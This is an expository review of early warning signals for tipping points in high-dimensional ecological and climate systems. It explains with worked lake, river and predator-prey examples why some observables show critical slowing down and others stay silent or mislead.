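# Choosing which observables carry early warning signals in high-dimensional systems

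## What is an early warning signal, and what is an observable?

A critical transition, or tipping point, is an abrupt change of a system to a different state when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. An early warning signal is a statistic of measured data, such as the variance, that should change before a critical transition. Most such signals rely on critical slowing down, in which the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the threshold. The slower recovery changes the system's ordinary fluctuations, so measuring them may reveal an approaching transition even if the threshold is unknown.

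Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, lists the extinction of a species, an epileptic seizure, a financial crisis and an abrupt climate shift as examples of such transitions. In each case the change is fast compared with the system's normal dynamics, and the new state is far from the old one. The theory began in physics, with the study of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, credit the ecologist Wissel with extending it to other systems that approach a threshold.

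### A lake that turns

Phosphorus washes into a lake from the surrounding land and feeds algae. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) uses a model that tracks phosphorus in the water and in the sediment. The water loses phosphorus through the outflow and sinking particles. The sediment releases some of it back into the water, and this release rises steeply once the water holds more than about 2 grams per square metre of lake. Additional phosphorus in the water then causes the sediment to release still more.

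The yearly input from the land is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that drives the system towards the threshold. The model lake has only a clear-water resting state when the input is below about 0.52 grams per square metre per year, and only an algae-rich one when it is above about 0.998. Between these values, both states are stable, and an unstable balance point separates them.

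If the input rises slowly, the clear state shifts a little and the unstable point moves towards it. At an input of 0.998 the two meet and disappear in a fold bifurcation. Just before that point, the water in the model holds about 1.35 grams per square metre, and afterwards the only resting state left is at about 5.4. Cutting the input back to 0.9 does not restore clear water, because the algae-rich state is stable there too; the input has to fall below 0.52. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

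A lake can also pass the threshold without jumping immediately. When Batt and colleagues raised the input continuously over 200 simulated years, the phosphorus in the water lagged so far behind its resting value that no abrupt change appeared before the run ended.

### Slowing down in one variable

Close to a fold, the behaviour of very different systems reduces to one equation, the normal form:

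dx/dt = −x² + a

Here x is the state of the system and a measures the distance to the threshold, which lies at a = 0. For positive a, the right-hand side is zero at a stable point, x = √a, and an unstable point, x = −√a. The two points approach each other as a shrinks.

A deviation u = x − √a from the stable state follows du/dt = −2√a·u − u². For small u the last term is negligible, so the deviation decays exponentially at the rate 2√a. This recovery rate falls to zero at the fold.

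Random disturbances of strength s add s²dt to the variance of u in each short interval dt, while recovery removes 2 × 2√a × variance × dt. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(4√a), so the same disturbances produce wider fluctuations when recovery is weaker.

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between a measurement and the one just before it. After one unit of time, a fraction exp(−2√a) of any deviation is left, and the rest of the new value is noise added during that time. With one measurement per unit of time, the autocorrelation is therefore exp(−2√a). *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses the same expressions for the fold, with −λ in place of a.

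| Distance a | Recovery rate | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 s² | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 s² | 0.82 |

Because of the square root, most of the increase in variance happens near the threshold. Three quarters of the way from a = 1 to the threshold, the variance has only doubled. It reaches ten times its starting value when one hundredth of the distance is left.

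By then, random disturbances may already have tipped the system. At a = 0.01 the unstable point lies 0.2 below the stable one. If s is 0.1, the typical fluctuation is about 0.16, so one only slightly larger than that can push the system past the unstable point before a reaches zero. An observer therefore needs disturbances that are large enough to measure but too small to tip the system.

The sampling interval also matters, because measurements taken too far apart miss the recovery altogether. With one measurement every ten units of time, the autocorrelation at a = 0.01 is only 0.14, the same as at a = 1 with one measurement per unit of time.

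### How analysts read the signals

Real data come as a single record in which the resting state drifts. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the routine that many later studies follow and illustrates it with a simulated resource that collapses as harvesting increases.

Analysts first detrend the record by fitting a smooth curve and keeping the residuals, because an upward drift alone would raise both variance and autocorrelation. But a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

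Next they calculate the variance or autocorrelation of the residuals in a moving window, often half the length of the record. They shift the window forward and repeat the calculation, which produces a series showing how the statistic has changed. Long windows give steadier estimates but blur recent change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite 30 to 50 observations per window as a minimum.

Most studies measure the trend with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This is the number of pairs of values in the new series in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the variances 1, 2, 4, 3 there are six pairs, five rising and one falling, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has τ = 1, and one without a trend has τ near 0.

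Whether a given τ is large depends on how the analyst obtained it. For 50 independent values, chance gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.1, but values from neighbouring windows are far from independent because the windows share most of their data. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, simulated a harvested population 400 times with the harvest rate fixed at 1.1, well below its critical value of 2.60. Lengthening the windows from 5 per cent of the record to half of it raised the share of simulations that reached a particular τ from a tenth to four tenths. They recommend a version of the trend test that allows for the overlap between windows.

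Even a τ that passes such a test does not establish that a threshold is near. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, points out that τ can come close to 1 far from any threshold if the noise is growing, and that it does not measure how far away a threshold is.

The routine has been tested on a whole lake. In 2015 researchers fertilised Peter Lake in Michigan from day 152 of the year and left neighbouring Paul Lake alone. Every five minutes, probes measured chlorophyll fluorescence, the light that algal pigment gives off. Batt and colleagues later removed trends and the daily cycle from these readings and computed autocorrelation in 28-day windows. From about day 170, autocorrelation rose sharply in Peter Lake relative to Paul Lake, whether they used the five-minute readings or averages over an hour, a day or two days.

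This reading depends on the untreated lake, because its autocorrelation also peaked around day 170. The researchers stopped fertilising Peter Lake on day 180, after warning signals had appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how close the lake had come to a threshold. Batt and colleagues also compare the bloom to a Hopf bifurcation rather than a fold. At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to oscillations. Warning signals are less promising for lakes under ordinary monitoring, according to *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023).

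### Slowing down and transitions can come apart

Some systems recover more and more slowly from disturbances but never tip. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model in which a prey population declines smoothly as grazing increases. Variance and autocorrelation both rise during the decline, although the model has no threshold.

Other systems tip without slowing down. In a noise-driven transition, random disturbances push the system past the unstable point while its recovery rate stays the same. If the disturbances have been growing, the variance rises anyway. The autocorrelation in the formula above does not depend on s, which is a good reason to look at both statistics together. But this is only a partial safeguard. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that both can rise in a system with no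 threshold if the disturbances become more correlated in time.

A rate-driven transition happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. The stable state persists, but it moves so quickly that the system ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down before such a transition, whereas Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, hold that warning signals could appear. A single large shock, such as a megafire, gives no warning of this kind.

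### State variables and observables

In the normal form, the quantity that slows down is also the one measured. This is rarely true in systems with many variables. A state variable is one of the quantities that together determine how the system evolves. In the lake model, the state variables are the phosphorus in the water and the phosphorus in the sediment. An observable is anything an observer can measure, and it usually depends on several state variables at once. For example, chlorophyll fluorescence is an observable that varies with both the amount of algae and the time of day.

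Two variables are enough to show why the choice of observable matters. Imagine a lake with two equal basins joined by a wide channel. Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of phosphorus in each basin from its resting value. The pair (x₁, x₂) is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Each basin recovers by itself at a rate r, and the channel evens out differences between them:

dx₁/dt = −r·x₁ + 4(x₂ − x₁)

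dx₂/dt = −r·x₂ + 4(x₁ − x₂)

The four coefficients in these equations form the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small deviation in each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. Most deviations change direction as they shrink, but those along two particular directions do not. If both basins are equally high, no water flows through the channel, and the deviation shrinks at the slow rate r. If one is high and the other equally low, flow through the channel reduces the difference, and the deviation shrinks at the faster rate r + 8. These two directions are the Jacobian's eigenvectors, and the matching rates, with a minus sign, are its eigenvalues. The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the largest real part, here −r. It sets the slowest recovery rate and reaches zero at a fold. Its eigenvector, in which both basins rise or fall together, is the slow direction.

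Suppose independent random disturbances of strength 1 act on each basin, and r falls from 2 to 0.2, as the recovery rate did between the first and last rows of the table. Plotted against each other, the readings from the two basins form a cloud of points. The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape by listing the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair, which is positive when the two tend to be high at the same time. As r falls, the variance of each basin grows from 0.15 to 1.28 and the covariance from 0.10 to 1.22, so the compact cloud stretches into a long, thin one along the slow direction.

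Two people observing the same lake when it is equally close to its threshold can see different amounts of this change, depending on what they measure. The variance of the total, x₁ + x₂, grows tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, while the variance of the difference, x₁ − x₂, grows only from 0.10 to 0.12. That rise of about a fifth is no larger than the usual error of a variance estimated from 50 independent readings, so someone who recorded only the difference would probably notice nothing.

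Unrelated fluctuations can have a similar effect. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that if an observable mixes the slow direction with another process that fluctuates steadily, that process can hide the rise until the threshold is very close. They conclude that the lack of a clear signal is not evidence of safety.

With two basins and known equations, the total is the obvious thing to measure, but the choice is seldom so clear in field data. In a record of diatoms (single-celled algae with glassy shells) from Foy Lake, several species became more variable before the community changed abruptly about 1,300 years ago, but most gave no warning. According to *Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* (2014), nobody could have identified the useful species in advance. Hastings and colleagues state that, in general, the autocorrelation of an observable gives warning only if the observable has a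 large component along the slow direction. An observer who does not know that direction must still choose which of dozens or thousands of measurements to watch.

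## Why do some variables slow down visibly and others not?

In the lake with two joined basins, the total amount of phosphorus gave a clear warning, while the difference between the basins gave almost none. The same happens in systems with any number of variables. A short calculation explains why and gives a simple formula for the fluctuations close to a threshold. Farther from the threshold, the terms that the formula leaves out can hide or reverse the signal.

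### The covariance equation

Let z be the list of all the variables' deviations from their resting values. As long as the deviations are small, the rate of change of each variable is close to a weighted sum of them. Treating it as exactly such a sum is linearisation, the same step that dropped the u² term from the normal form. With random disturbances added, it gives

dz = −Mz dt + B dW

M is the Jacobian with its signs reversed, so its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are recovery rates. The slowest, λ₁, reaches zero at a fold. dW is a list of independent random shocks during the short interval dt, and the matrix B sets how strongly each shock affects each variable.

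Let C be the covariance matrix. During dt, the shocks add BBᵀdt to it, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Recovery removes (MC + CMᵀ)dt. Once the fluctuations have settled, the two balance:

MC + CMᵀ = BBᵀ

This is the Lyapunov equation. With a single variable it reduces to 2 × recovery rate × variance = s², which gave the variance in the normal form. For the joined basins with r = 0.2, M has 4.2 on its diagonal and −4 elsewhere, and solving the equation gives the variances and covariance stated earlier.

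### One term outgrows the others

*A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) solves the equation with the eigenvectors of M. The eigenvectors described earlier are right eigenvectors v, which satisfy Mv = λv. The one for λ₁ is the slow direction.

A left eigenvector w satisfies wᵀM = λwᵀ. It is a set of weights, one for each variable, and wᵀz is the corresponding weighted sum of the deviations. For the left eigenvector that belongs to λ₁, multiplying the linear equation by wᵀ gives

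d(wᵀz) = −λ₁(wᵀz) dt + wᵀB dW

Because the other variables have dropped out, this weighted sum behaves exactly like a one-variable system with recovery rate λ₁ and disturbances of strength s_eff, where s_eff² = wᵀBBᵀw. Its variance is therefore s_eff²/(2λ₁).

Any deviation z is a sum of pieces along the right eigenvectors vₖ. If each left eigenvector wₖ is scaled so that wₖᵀvₖ = 1, the piece along vₖ has size wₖᵀz. Per unit of time, shocks add wₖᵀBBᵀwₗ to the covariance between the sizes of pieces k and l, and recovery removes λₖ + λₗ times that covariance. These rates balance as before, so the covariance is wₖᵀBBᵀwₗ/(λₖ + λₗ). C is the sum of these covariances over all k and l, each multiplied by the matrix vₖvₗᵀ.

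As the system nears the threshold, λ₁ shrinks towards zero and the other rates do not. Only the term with k = l = 1 has a denominator that vanishes, so that term eventually dwarfs the rest:

C ≈ (s_eff²/2λ₁) vvᵀ

Masuda proves that the omitted terms stay bounded if λ₁ is real and the other recovery rates stay above some fixed positive value. The matrix vvᵀ has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of v. The cloud of points therefore stretches into a long, thin shape along the slow direction.

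The formula gives the variance of any observable. For variable i alone, the variance is about s_eff²vᵢ²/(2λ₁), and for a weighted sum with weights g, it is about s_eff²(gᵀv)²/(2λ₁). The distance to the threshold enters through λ₁ and the disturbances through s_eff². Both are the same for every observable, so the choice of observable affects only the factor vᵢ² or (gᵀv)².

That factor can differ greatly between variables. If v has length one, its squared entries add up to one, and each squared entry is that variable's share of the signal. A variable with an entry of 0.9 carries 81 times as much signal as one with an entry of 0.1. In a network of 1,000 nodes, each node carries a thousandth of the signal if the slow direction involves them all equally, and most carry almost none if it involves only a few.

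Two species that help each other show how these differences arise. Suppose species A limits its own growth with strength 1, species B limits its own with strength 4, and each raises the other's growth with strength 2. This pair is exactly at a threshold, and its slow direction is (2, 1), so species A fluctuates twice as widely as B and has four times the variance. Patterson, Strang and Abbott (2021), in *When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals*, derive general rules for choosing which species to monitor. For two competitors or two mutualists, they recommend the species with the weaker effect on itself, and for a consumer and its resource, the one with the weaker effect on the other. They found that the rules also appear to hold in at least some larger communities.

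The slow direction also has a geometric interpretation. In *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that large random excursions head mostly towards the edge state, an unstable state on the boundary between two stable ones, and reach further along that path as the stable state and the edge state get closer. In the normal form, the edge state is the unstable point. Near a fold, the stable and unstable points approach each other along v, so an observable that barely distinguishes between them will also barely show the slowing.

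### Where the signal appears and what excites it

In the joined basins, influence ran equally in both directions, so M was symmetric and the left and right eigenvectors were the same. When influence runs mostly one way, they can be very different. Imagine two lakes on a river. Phosphorus from the upper lake flows into the lower one, but nothing flows back:

dx₁/dt = −r₁x₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ − r₂x₂

Suppose first that the lower lake is nearing a threshold, so that r₂ falls while r₁ stays at 2. The right eigenvector is (0, 1) because the upper lake takes no part in the slow recovery. The left eigenvector is (1/(2 − r₂), 1). Its first entry is nonzero because a disturbance to the upper lake soon reaches the lower one and lingers there.

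If the upper lake is the one nearing a threshold, r₁ falls while r₂ stays at 2. The slow direction is then proportional to (2 − r₁, 1), so it includes both lakes. But the left eigenvector has a zero entry for the lower lake, because a disturbance there never travels upstream.

The table shows the exact variances as the falling recovery rate goes from 1 to 0.1, with disturbances of strength 1 wherever they occur.

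| Lake nearing its threshold | Lakes disturbed | Variance, upper lake | Variance, lower lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Both | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.58 → 6.19 |
| Lower | Upper only | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 1.19 |
| Upper | Both | 0.50 → 5.00 | 0.33 → 1.44 |
| Upper | Lower only | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

When the lower lake is at risk, the upper lake is a silent variable, meaning it gives no detectable warning although the system is near a threshold. Even if all the disturbances strike the upper lake, the signal appears only in the lower one. In the bottom row, the upper lake is close to tipping, but nothing disturbs it, so no measurement of either lake shows any change. Choosing a better observable cannot help if the disturbances never excite the slow direction.

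Masuda identifies a large class of systems in which this cannot happen. In a cooperative system, an increase in one variable never lowers the growth of another. If every variable can also influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, all entries of v and w are positive before the threshold. Independent disturbances to every variable then always excite the slow direction, and every variable has a component in it, though perhaps a small one. The river is outside this class because not every variable in it can influence every other. Predator-prey systems are outside it because they are not cooperative, and in a model with juvenile and adult prey some variables are silent.

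The left eigenvector can also cause false alarms. Suppose the recovery rates stay at 2 for the upper lake and 1 for the lower, while the influence of the upper lake on the lower grows from 1 to 10. The variance of the lower lake rises from 0.58 to 8.83 and its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.40 to 0.59, even though neither lake recovers more slowly. The growing influence lengthens w, so the same disturbances have a larger effect.

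Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) give an extreme example of this effect in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*. In their two-variable model, the eigenvalues stay fixed, but as the eigenvectors become nearly parallel, the variance rises a thousandfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation reaches 0.9997. They conclude that a warning depends jointly on the slow direction, the observable and how the system is being pushed, not on the dynamics alone.

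They also offer a test for amplification, which is to multiply the variance of an observable by the slowest recovery rate and divide by half the variance that fresh disturbances add to it per unit of time. The result is exactly 1 for a single variable with ordinary noise. Chekroun and Lucarini prove that it cannot exceed 1 in a reversible system, one whose fluctuations look the same when a recording runs backwards, so a value above 1 points to amplification. For the lower lake, the value rises from 1.2 to 17.7 as the influence grows. The test requires an estimate of the recovery rate, which is harder to obtain than a variance.

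### How a steady process hides the rise

Few instruments measure one direction alone. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider an observable that mixes the slow direction of a fold with an unrelated process that fluctuates steadily. Let s be the strength with which disturbances to the slow direction reach the observable, h the corresponding strength for the steady process, and b the recovery rate of that process. Because the two are independent, their variances add:

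variance = s²/(4√a) + h²/(2b)

The first term grows without limit as the distance a shrinks, while the second never changes.

Suppose that s = 1, b = 1, a starts at 0.5, and an observer notices a rise in variance once it reaches 50 per cent. With the slow direction alone, the observer notices the rise at a = 0.22, when a little under half the distance to a = 0 is left. Adding a steady process of equal strength (h = 1) delays this to a = 0.10. With h = 10, the variance starts at 50.35, of which the slow direction contributes only 0.35, so the observer notices nothing until a is about 0.0001.

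If disturbances of equal strength act on both processes, a ratio of ten corresponds to an observable at an angle of 84 degrees to the slow direction. In a system with hundreds of variables, the angle for an arbitrary observable will often be at least that large.

The autocorrelation is no better an indicator, because it is an average of the autocorrelations of the two processes, weighted by their variances. As a falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the autocorrelation of the slow direction alone rises from 0.24 to 0.82, but that of the mixture with h = 10 rises only from 0.37 to 0.39.

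In all these cases, how early the variance rises noticeably depends on the share of the starting variance that comes from the slow direction. If this share is S, the variance has risen by half when the remaining fraction of the distance is 1/(1 + 0.5/S)².

| Share of starting variance from the slow direction | Distance left when variance has risen by half |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
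| 1% | 0.04% |

An analyst who overlooks the mixture will also misjudge how much time is left. In the normal form, the distance is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so the analyst might use the rise in variance to estimate how much distance remains. Suppose that a has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves 2 per cent of the distance. In the mixture with h = 10, the variance has risen only from 50.35 to 52.5, and the analyst would calculate that 92 per cent remains. With h = 1 the estimate is 8 per cent, still four times the true value. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error is always an overestimate, because the steady part of the variance makes the relative increase smaller.

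### Position and velocity

A variable can be closely involved in a transition and still give no warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study a system with inertia, like a ball rolling in a valley whose floor gradually flattens. Close to the resting point, its position x and velocity y follow

dx = y dt

dy = −(αx + ηy) dt + s dW

Here η is the friction, and α is the curvature of the valley floor. The curvature falls to zero at the threshold. The covariance equation gives a covariance of zero between position and velocity, a velocity variance of s²/(2η), and a position variance equal to the velocity variance divided by α. As α approaches zero, the variance of position grows without limit, while the variance of velocity does not change.

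The slow direction v explains the difference. Near the threshold, a displaced ball returns slowly, at a rate of about α/η, so its velocity during the recovery is almost zero. The velocity entry of v therefore shrinks with λ₁, fast enough to cancel the growth in variance. The autocorrelation of velocity gives no warning either, because it tends to a fixed value below 1 that depends only on the friction.

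Analysts face a similar problem when they record changes instead of levels, as with growth rates. If a single variable has disturbances of strength 1 and its recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance of its level rises tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5. The variance of the change between consecutive readings only about doubles, from 0.43 to 0.91, and can never exceed 1. Taking differences is a common way to remove a trend, but here it also removes most of the signal.

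Strong friction makes the ball move sluggishly even in a steep valley, so the autocorrelation of its position is close to 1 long before the threshold. The autocorrelation can then rise only a little further, so an observer has to rely on the variance.

Disturbances that are correlated over time create another difficulty. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen model them with the same structure as the two lakes, with the source of the noise upstream. The variance of the slowing variable rises faster than it does with uncorrelated noise, but successive readings are also more alike, so each window contains less independent information and has to be longer. They conclude that the slower rise under uncorrelated noise may be easier to detect.

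### One disturbance, several variables

So far, the steady process has been independent of the slow one. In practice, the same event often disturbs many variables at once. A wet month, for example, washes phosphorus into every lake in a region. *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points* (Morr, Boers and Ashwin, 2024) shows that such shared disturbances can make the usual warning signals change in the wrong direction.

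Their example has two variables that do not influence each other at all. X is nearing a fold, so its recovery rate r falls. Y always recovers at the rate b. One source of noise acts only on X, with strength s. A second acts on X with strength c and on Y with strength h:

dX = −rX dt + s dW₁ + c dW₂

dY = −bY dt + h dW₂

The second source pushes both variables in the same direction, which adds ch to their covariance per unit of time. Over the same unit of time, recovery of X removes r times the covariance, and recovery of Y removes b times the covariance. The gain and losses balance when the covariance equals ch/(r + b), which is one of the bounded terms that the rank-one formula leaves out.

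The covariance grows as r falls, because X now holds on to the shared shocks for longer. In the sum X + Y this strengthens the warning. In the difference X − Y it works against the warning, since twice the covariance has to be subtracted:

variance of X − Y = (s² + c²)/(2r) + h²/(2b) − 2ch/(r + b)

As r falls, the first term rises and the last term subtracts more, so whether the total rises or falls depends on the parameter values. Morr and colleagues choose s = 0.1, c = 1, h = 2 and b = 1, and divide the difference by √2. The table shows this observable as X approaches the fold, with r = 2√a as in the normal form.

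| Distance a | Recovery rate of X | Variance of X | Variance of (X − Y)/√2 | Its lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Over the first nine tenths of the way to the threshold, variance and autocorrelation both fall by more than half, so an observer would conclude that the system was becoming more stable. The variance returns to its starting value only when 1.4 per cent of the distance is left. If the process ran in reverse, with X moving away from its threshold, both statistics would rise over most of the distance and cause a false alarm.

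Morr and colleagues checked these results in simulations of the full nonlinear system, with all disturbances a tenth as strong. The variance and autocorrelation, averaged over 20 runs, fell as the linear theory predicts. Four other indicators of slowing down, including two direct estimates of the recovery rate, also moved in the wrong direction. Using several statistics of the same observable therefore doesn't prevent a misleading result, because the problem comes from the observable itself.

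They also prove that whenever the two variables share a source of noise, the variance and autocorrelation of some mixtures keep falling from r = b to a rate as close to zero as one likes. These mixtures contain very little of X. With the strengths above, the variance of Y − εX keeps falling until r = 0.1 only if ε is below about 0.065, and until r = 0.01 only if it is below 0.0008. The fall is also slight. For ε = 0.065, the variance drops by about 5 per cent between r = 1 and r = 0.1, which an observer would probably read as no change. A large misleading fall, like the one in the table, has to end well before the threshold.

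Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, warn that some observables may also show the opposite of the expected signal in more realistic, high-dimensional systems. They recommend monitoring only observables built to capture the slowing. For nonlinear systems, they propose a function of the state whose expected value relaxes at a single slow rate. In a linear system, the weighted sum wᵀz has this property.

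### In the limit and before it

In high-dimensional systems, the claim that slowing down is generic, so that almost any observable will show it, seems to contradict the claim that most observables are useless. The mathematics supports the first claim only in the limit, where the variance of every observable with gᵀv ≠ 0 grows without bound if the disturbances excite the slow direction. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen confirm this for their own examples, including the misleading ones, as do Morr and colleagues.

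Even in the limit, the exceptions to "almost any" can include the particular variables that people usually measure. A weighted sum with arbitrary weights will almost never have gᵀv exactly equal to zero, but for one of these variables gᵀv can be exactly zero without any coincidence. It is enough that influence runs one way, as it does on a river, or that the variable is the rate of change of another.

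The larger problem is that no real system reaches the limit in its original state, because random disturbances can carry it past the unstable point first. This risk grows faster than the recovery rate falls. Chekroun and Lucarini find that, at a distance a from a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to a^(1/2), whereas the barrier that holds the system in place is proportional to a^(3/2). When nine tenths of the distance is gone, the recovery rate is still 32 per cent of its original value, but the barrier is down to 3 per cent.

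A standard formula for escape times, due to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, can be used to estimate when random disturbances will tip the system, and so by when a warning must appear. For the normal form with disturbances of strength 0.1, the average wait before a random escape is roughly 46,000 units of time at a = 0.1 but only about 280 at a = 0.05. In the simulations of Morr and colleagues, the disturbances to X have almost exactly this strength, and a takes about 450 units of time to fall by 0.05, so such a system will typically tip when a is around 0.05. At that point the variance of their misleading observable is still only 40 per cent of its starting value, and the rise that theory guarantees would come after the system had tipped.

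The same deadline limits which observables are useful. For the variance to rise by half between a = 1 and a = 0.05, the slow direction has to supply at least a seventh of the observable's starting variance, assuming the rest is steady and independent. With weaker disturbances, the system survives closer to the fold, and a smaller share is enough. The mixture with h = 10 is an extreme case because it gives its warning at a = 0.0001. For the system to last that long, the disturbances to the slow direction would have to be far weaker than 0.004, so weak that at the start, when a = 0.5, the system would typically stray less than a six-hundredth of the way to the unstable point.

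The linear theory also breaks down near the threshold. Masuda points out that large excursions leave the region where linearisation is accurate, possibly well before the fold. The calculation assumes that conditions change slowly compared with recovery, which becomes harder to satisfy as recovery slows. The rank-one formula is most exact near the threshold, where these problems make it hardest to use. Farther away, where a warning would still be useful, the terms it neglects can be as large as the signal. These terms depend on which steady processes and shared disturbances the observable picks up.

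## Which variables carried the signal in ecological and climate studies?

In the example of two lakes on a river, one lake showed no early warning signal because influence ran only downstream. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes an ecosystem model in which the variable without a signal is the species that collapses.

### A predator that collapses without warning

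The model follows a prey species with two life stages and a predator that eats only the adults. J, A and P are the densities of juveniles, adults and predators:

dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − μP

Adults produce juveniles, which mature at a total rate of J/(1 + J²). Maturation is fastest at J = 1 and slows when juveniles are more crowded. The last term in each line represents deaths, and the predators' death rate μ is the control parameter.

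Predators help to maintain their own food supply. They eat adults, which keeps births down, so the juveniles stay uncrowded and mature quickly. If the predator death rate μ rises, more adults survive and breed, the juveniles become crowded, and fewer of them grow into the adults that predators eat. The state with many predators disappears in a fold at μ ≈ 0.553. Predator density then drops from about 0.80 to 0.10, while juvenile density rises from 1.1 to 8.8. The predators recover only if μ falls below about 0.435.

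Boerlijst and colleagues raised μ from 0.4 towards the fold in steps of 0.001. At each step they ran the model for 60,000 units of time and used the last 50,000 to calculate the autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. No field study has that much data, so short records cannot explain a missing signal. Random disturbances changed the death rates in every unit of time, in four different ways:

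| Death rates disturbed | Juveniles | Adults | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | Clear warning | None | None |
| Adults only | None | None | None |
| All three, independently | Clear warning | None | None |
| All three, identically | None | None | None |

When disturbances affected only adults, or affected all three groups identically, the autocorrelation of every variable fell before the collapse, as if the ecosystem were becoming more stable.

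The eigenvectors explain the results in the table. At the fold, the slow direction is (1, 0, −0.09) for juveniles, adults and predators respectively. The adult component is zero because, by the last equation, predator numbers hold steady only when A = μ, so the stable and unstable states have the same number of adults. At μ = 0.5, for example, juvenile density is 0.68 in the stable state and 2.0 in the unstable one, and predator density is 0.83 in the stable state and 0.70 in the unstable one, but adult density is 0.5 in both.

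The left eigenvector at the fold is (1, 0, −1.25), so disturbances to juveniles and predators excite the slow direction with opposite signs, and disturbances to adults do not excite it. A bad year for juveniles directly lowers their number, while a bad year for predators raises it because more adults survive to breed. When the same bad year affects all three groups, the two effects nearly cancel, and the slow direction receives about 1 per cent of the variance it would receive from the juvenile disturbances alone.

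That near-cancellation is a coincidence of the chosen parameters. If each adult produced twice as many young, the figure would be about 60 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The lack of signal in the adults is more robust, because both of their values are zero for any parameters in this model.

The other two eigenvectors describe an oscillation between predators and adult prey. Its decay rate rises from about 0.08 when μ is 0.4 to about 0.45 at the fold, so disturbances that excite only this oscillation fade faster as the collapse approaches, which explains the falling autocorrelation.

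Boerlijst and colleagues found that the collapse still came without early warning when they made the disturbances to adults correlated in time or changed adult numbers directly. The opposite threshold, at μ ≈ 0.435, also came without early warning when the disturbances affected adults.

They also tested an older, much more detailed model with three levels in the food chain, which tracks the body size of every consumer. They disturbed the death rates of the juvenile consumers independently of one another and raised the predators' death rate towards about 0.038, where a collapse occurs. Neither juvenile nor adult consumers showed a warning signal, so monitoring juveniles, the obvious lesson from the small model, fails in the larger one.

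Monitoring programmes may not follow the lesson even where it holds. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that surveys of exploited fish stocks often count only the older, more mature fish.

### Which species should an ecologist watch?

The four treatments have the same threshold and slow direction and differ only in their disturbances. This fits *When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals*, which attributes the strength of a species' signal to the noise and the system's response to it, as well as to slowing down itself. A species can therefore be a good indicator in a dry decade, when drought directly affects its numbers, and a poor one when most disturbances directly affect its competitors instead.

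Ecologists call the species that shows slowing down most clearly the best-indicator species. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* links finding this species to finding the slowest direction, using a chain of four competing species. As the environment changes, the number of individuals the habitat can support changes by a different amount for each species. Growth rates and the strength of competition also differ at random, so a species' place in the chain is not enough to identify the best indicator.

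Choosing which variables to observe is easier in communities whose members mostly help one another. In *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2019) simulated pollinators that compete with each other and depend on a shared set of plants. They gradually changed which plants each pollinator relied on until the community tipped, and repeated this 1,000 times for each set of conditions.

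Before a transition, the pollinators' abundances varied more and more along a single line. Lever and colleagues scored each species using the direction of this line and the side towards which the fluctuations were skewed. A large negative score meant the species was expected to decline steeply. They counted a forecast as accurate if the line was closer to the direction of the actual change than 99 per cent of random directions and the skew pointed the right way.

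Nearly all forecasts were accurate when species of the same type did not compete, compared with about half under the strongest competition tested. Many of the communities with the strongest competition began to oscillate at the threshold, and where they ended up then depended on chance.

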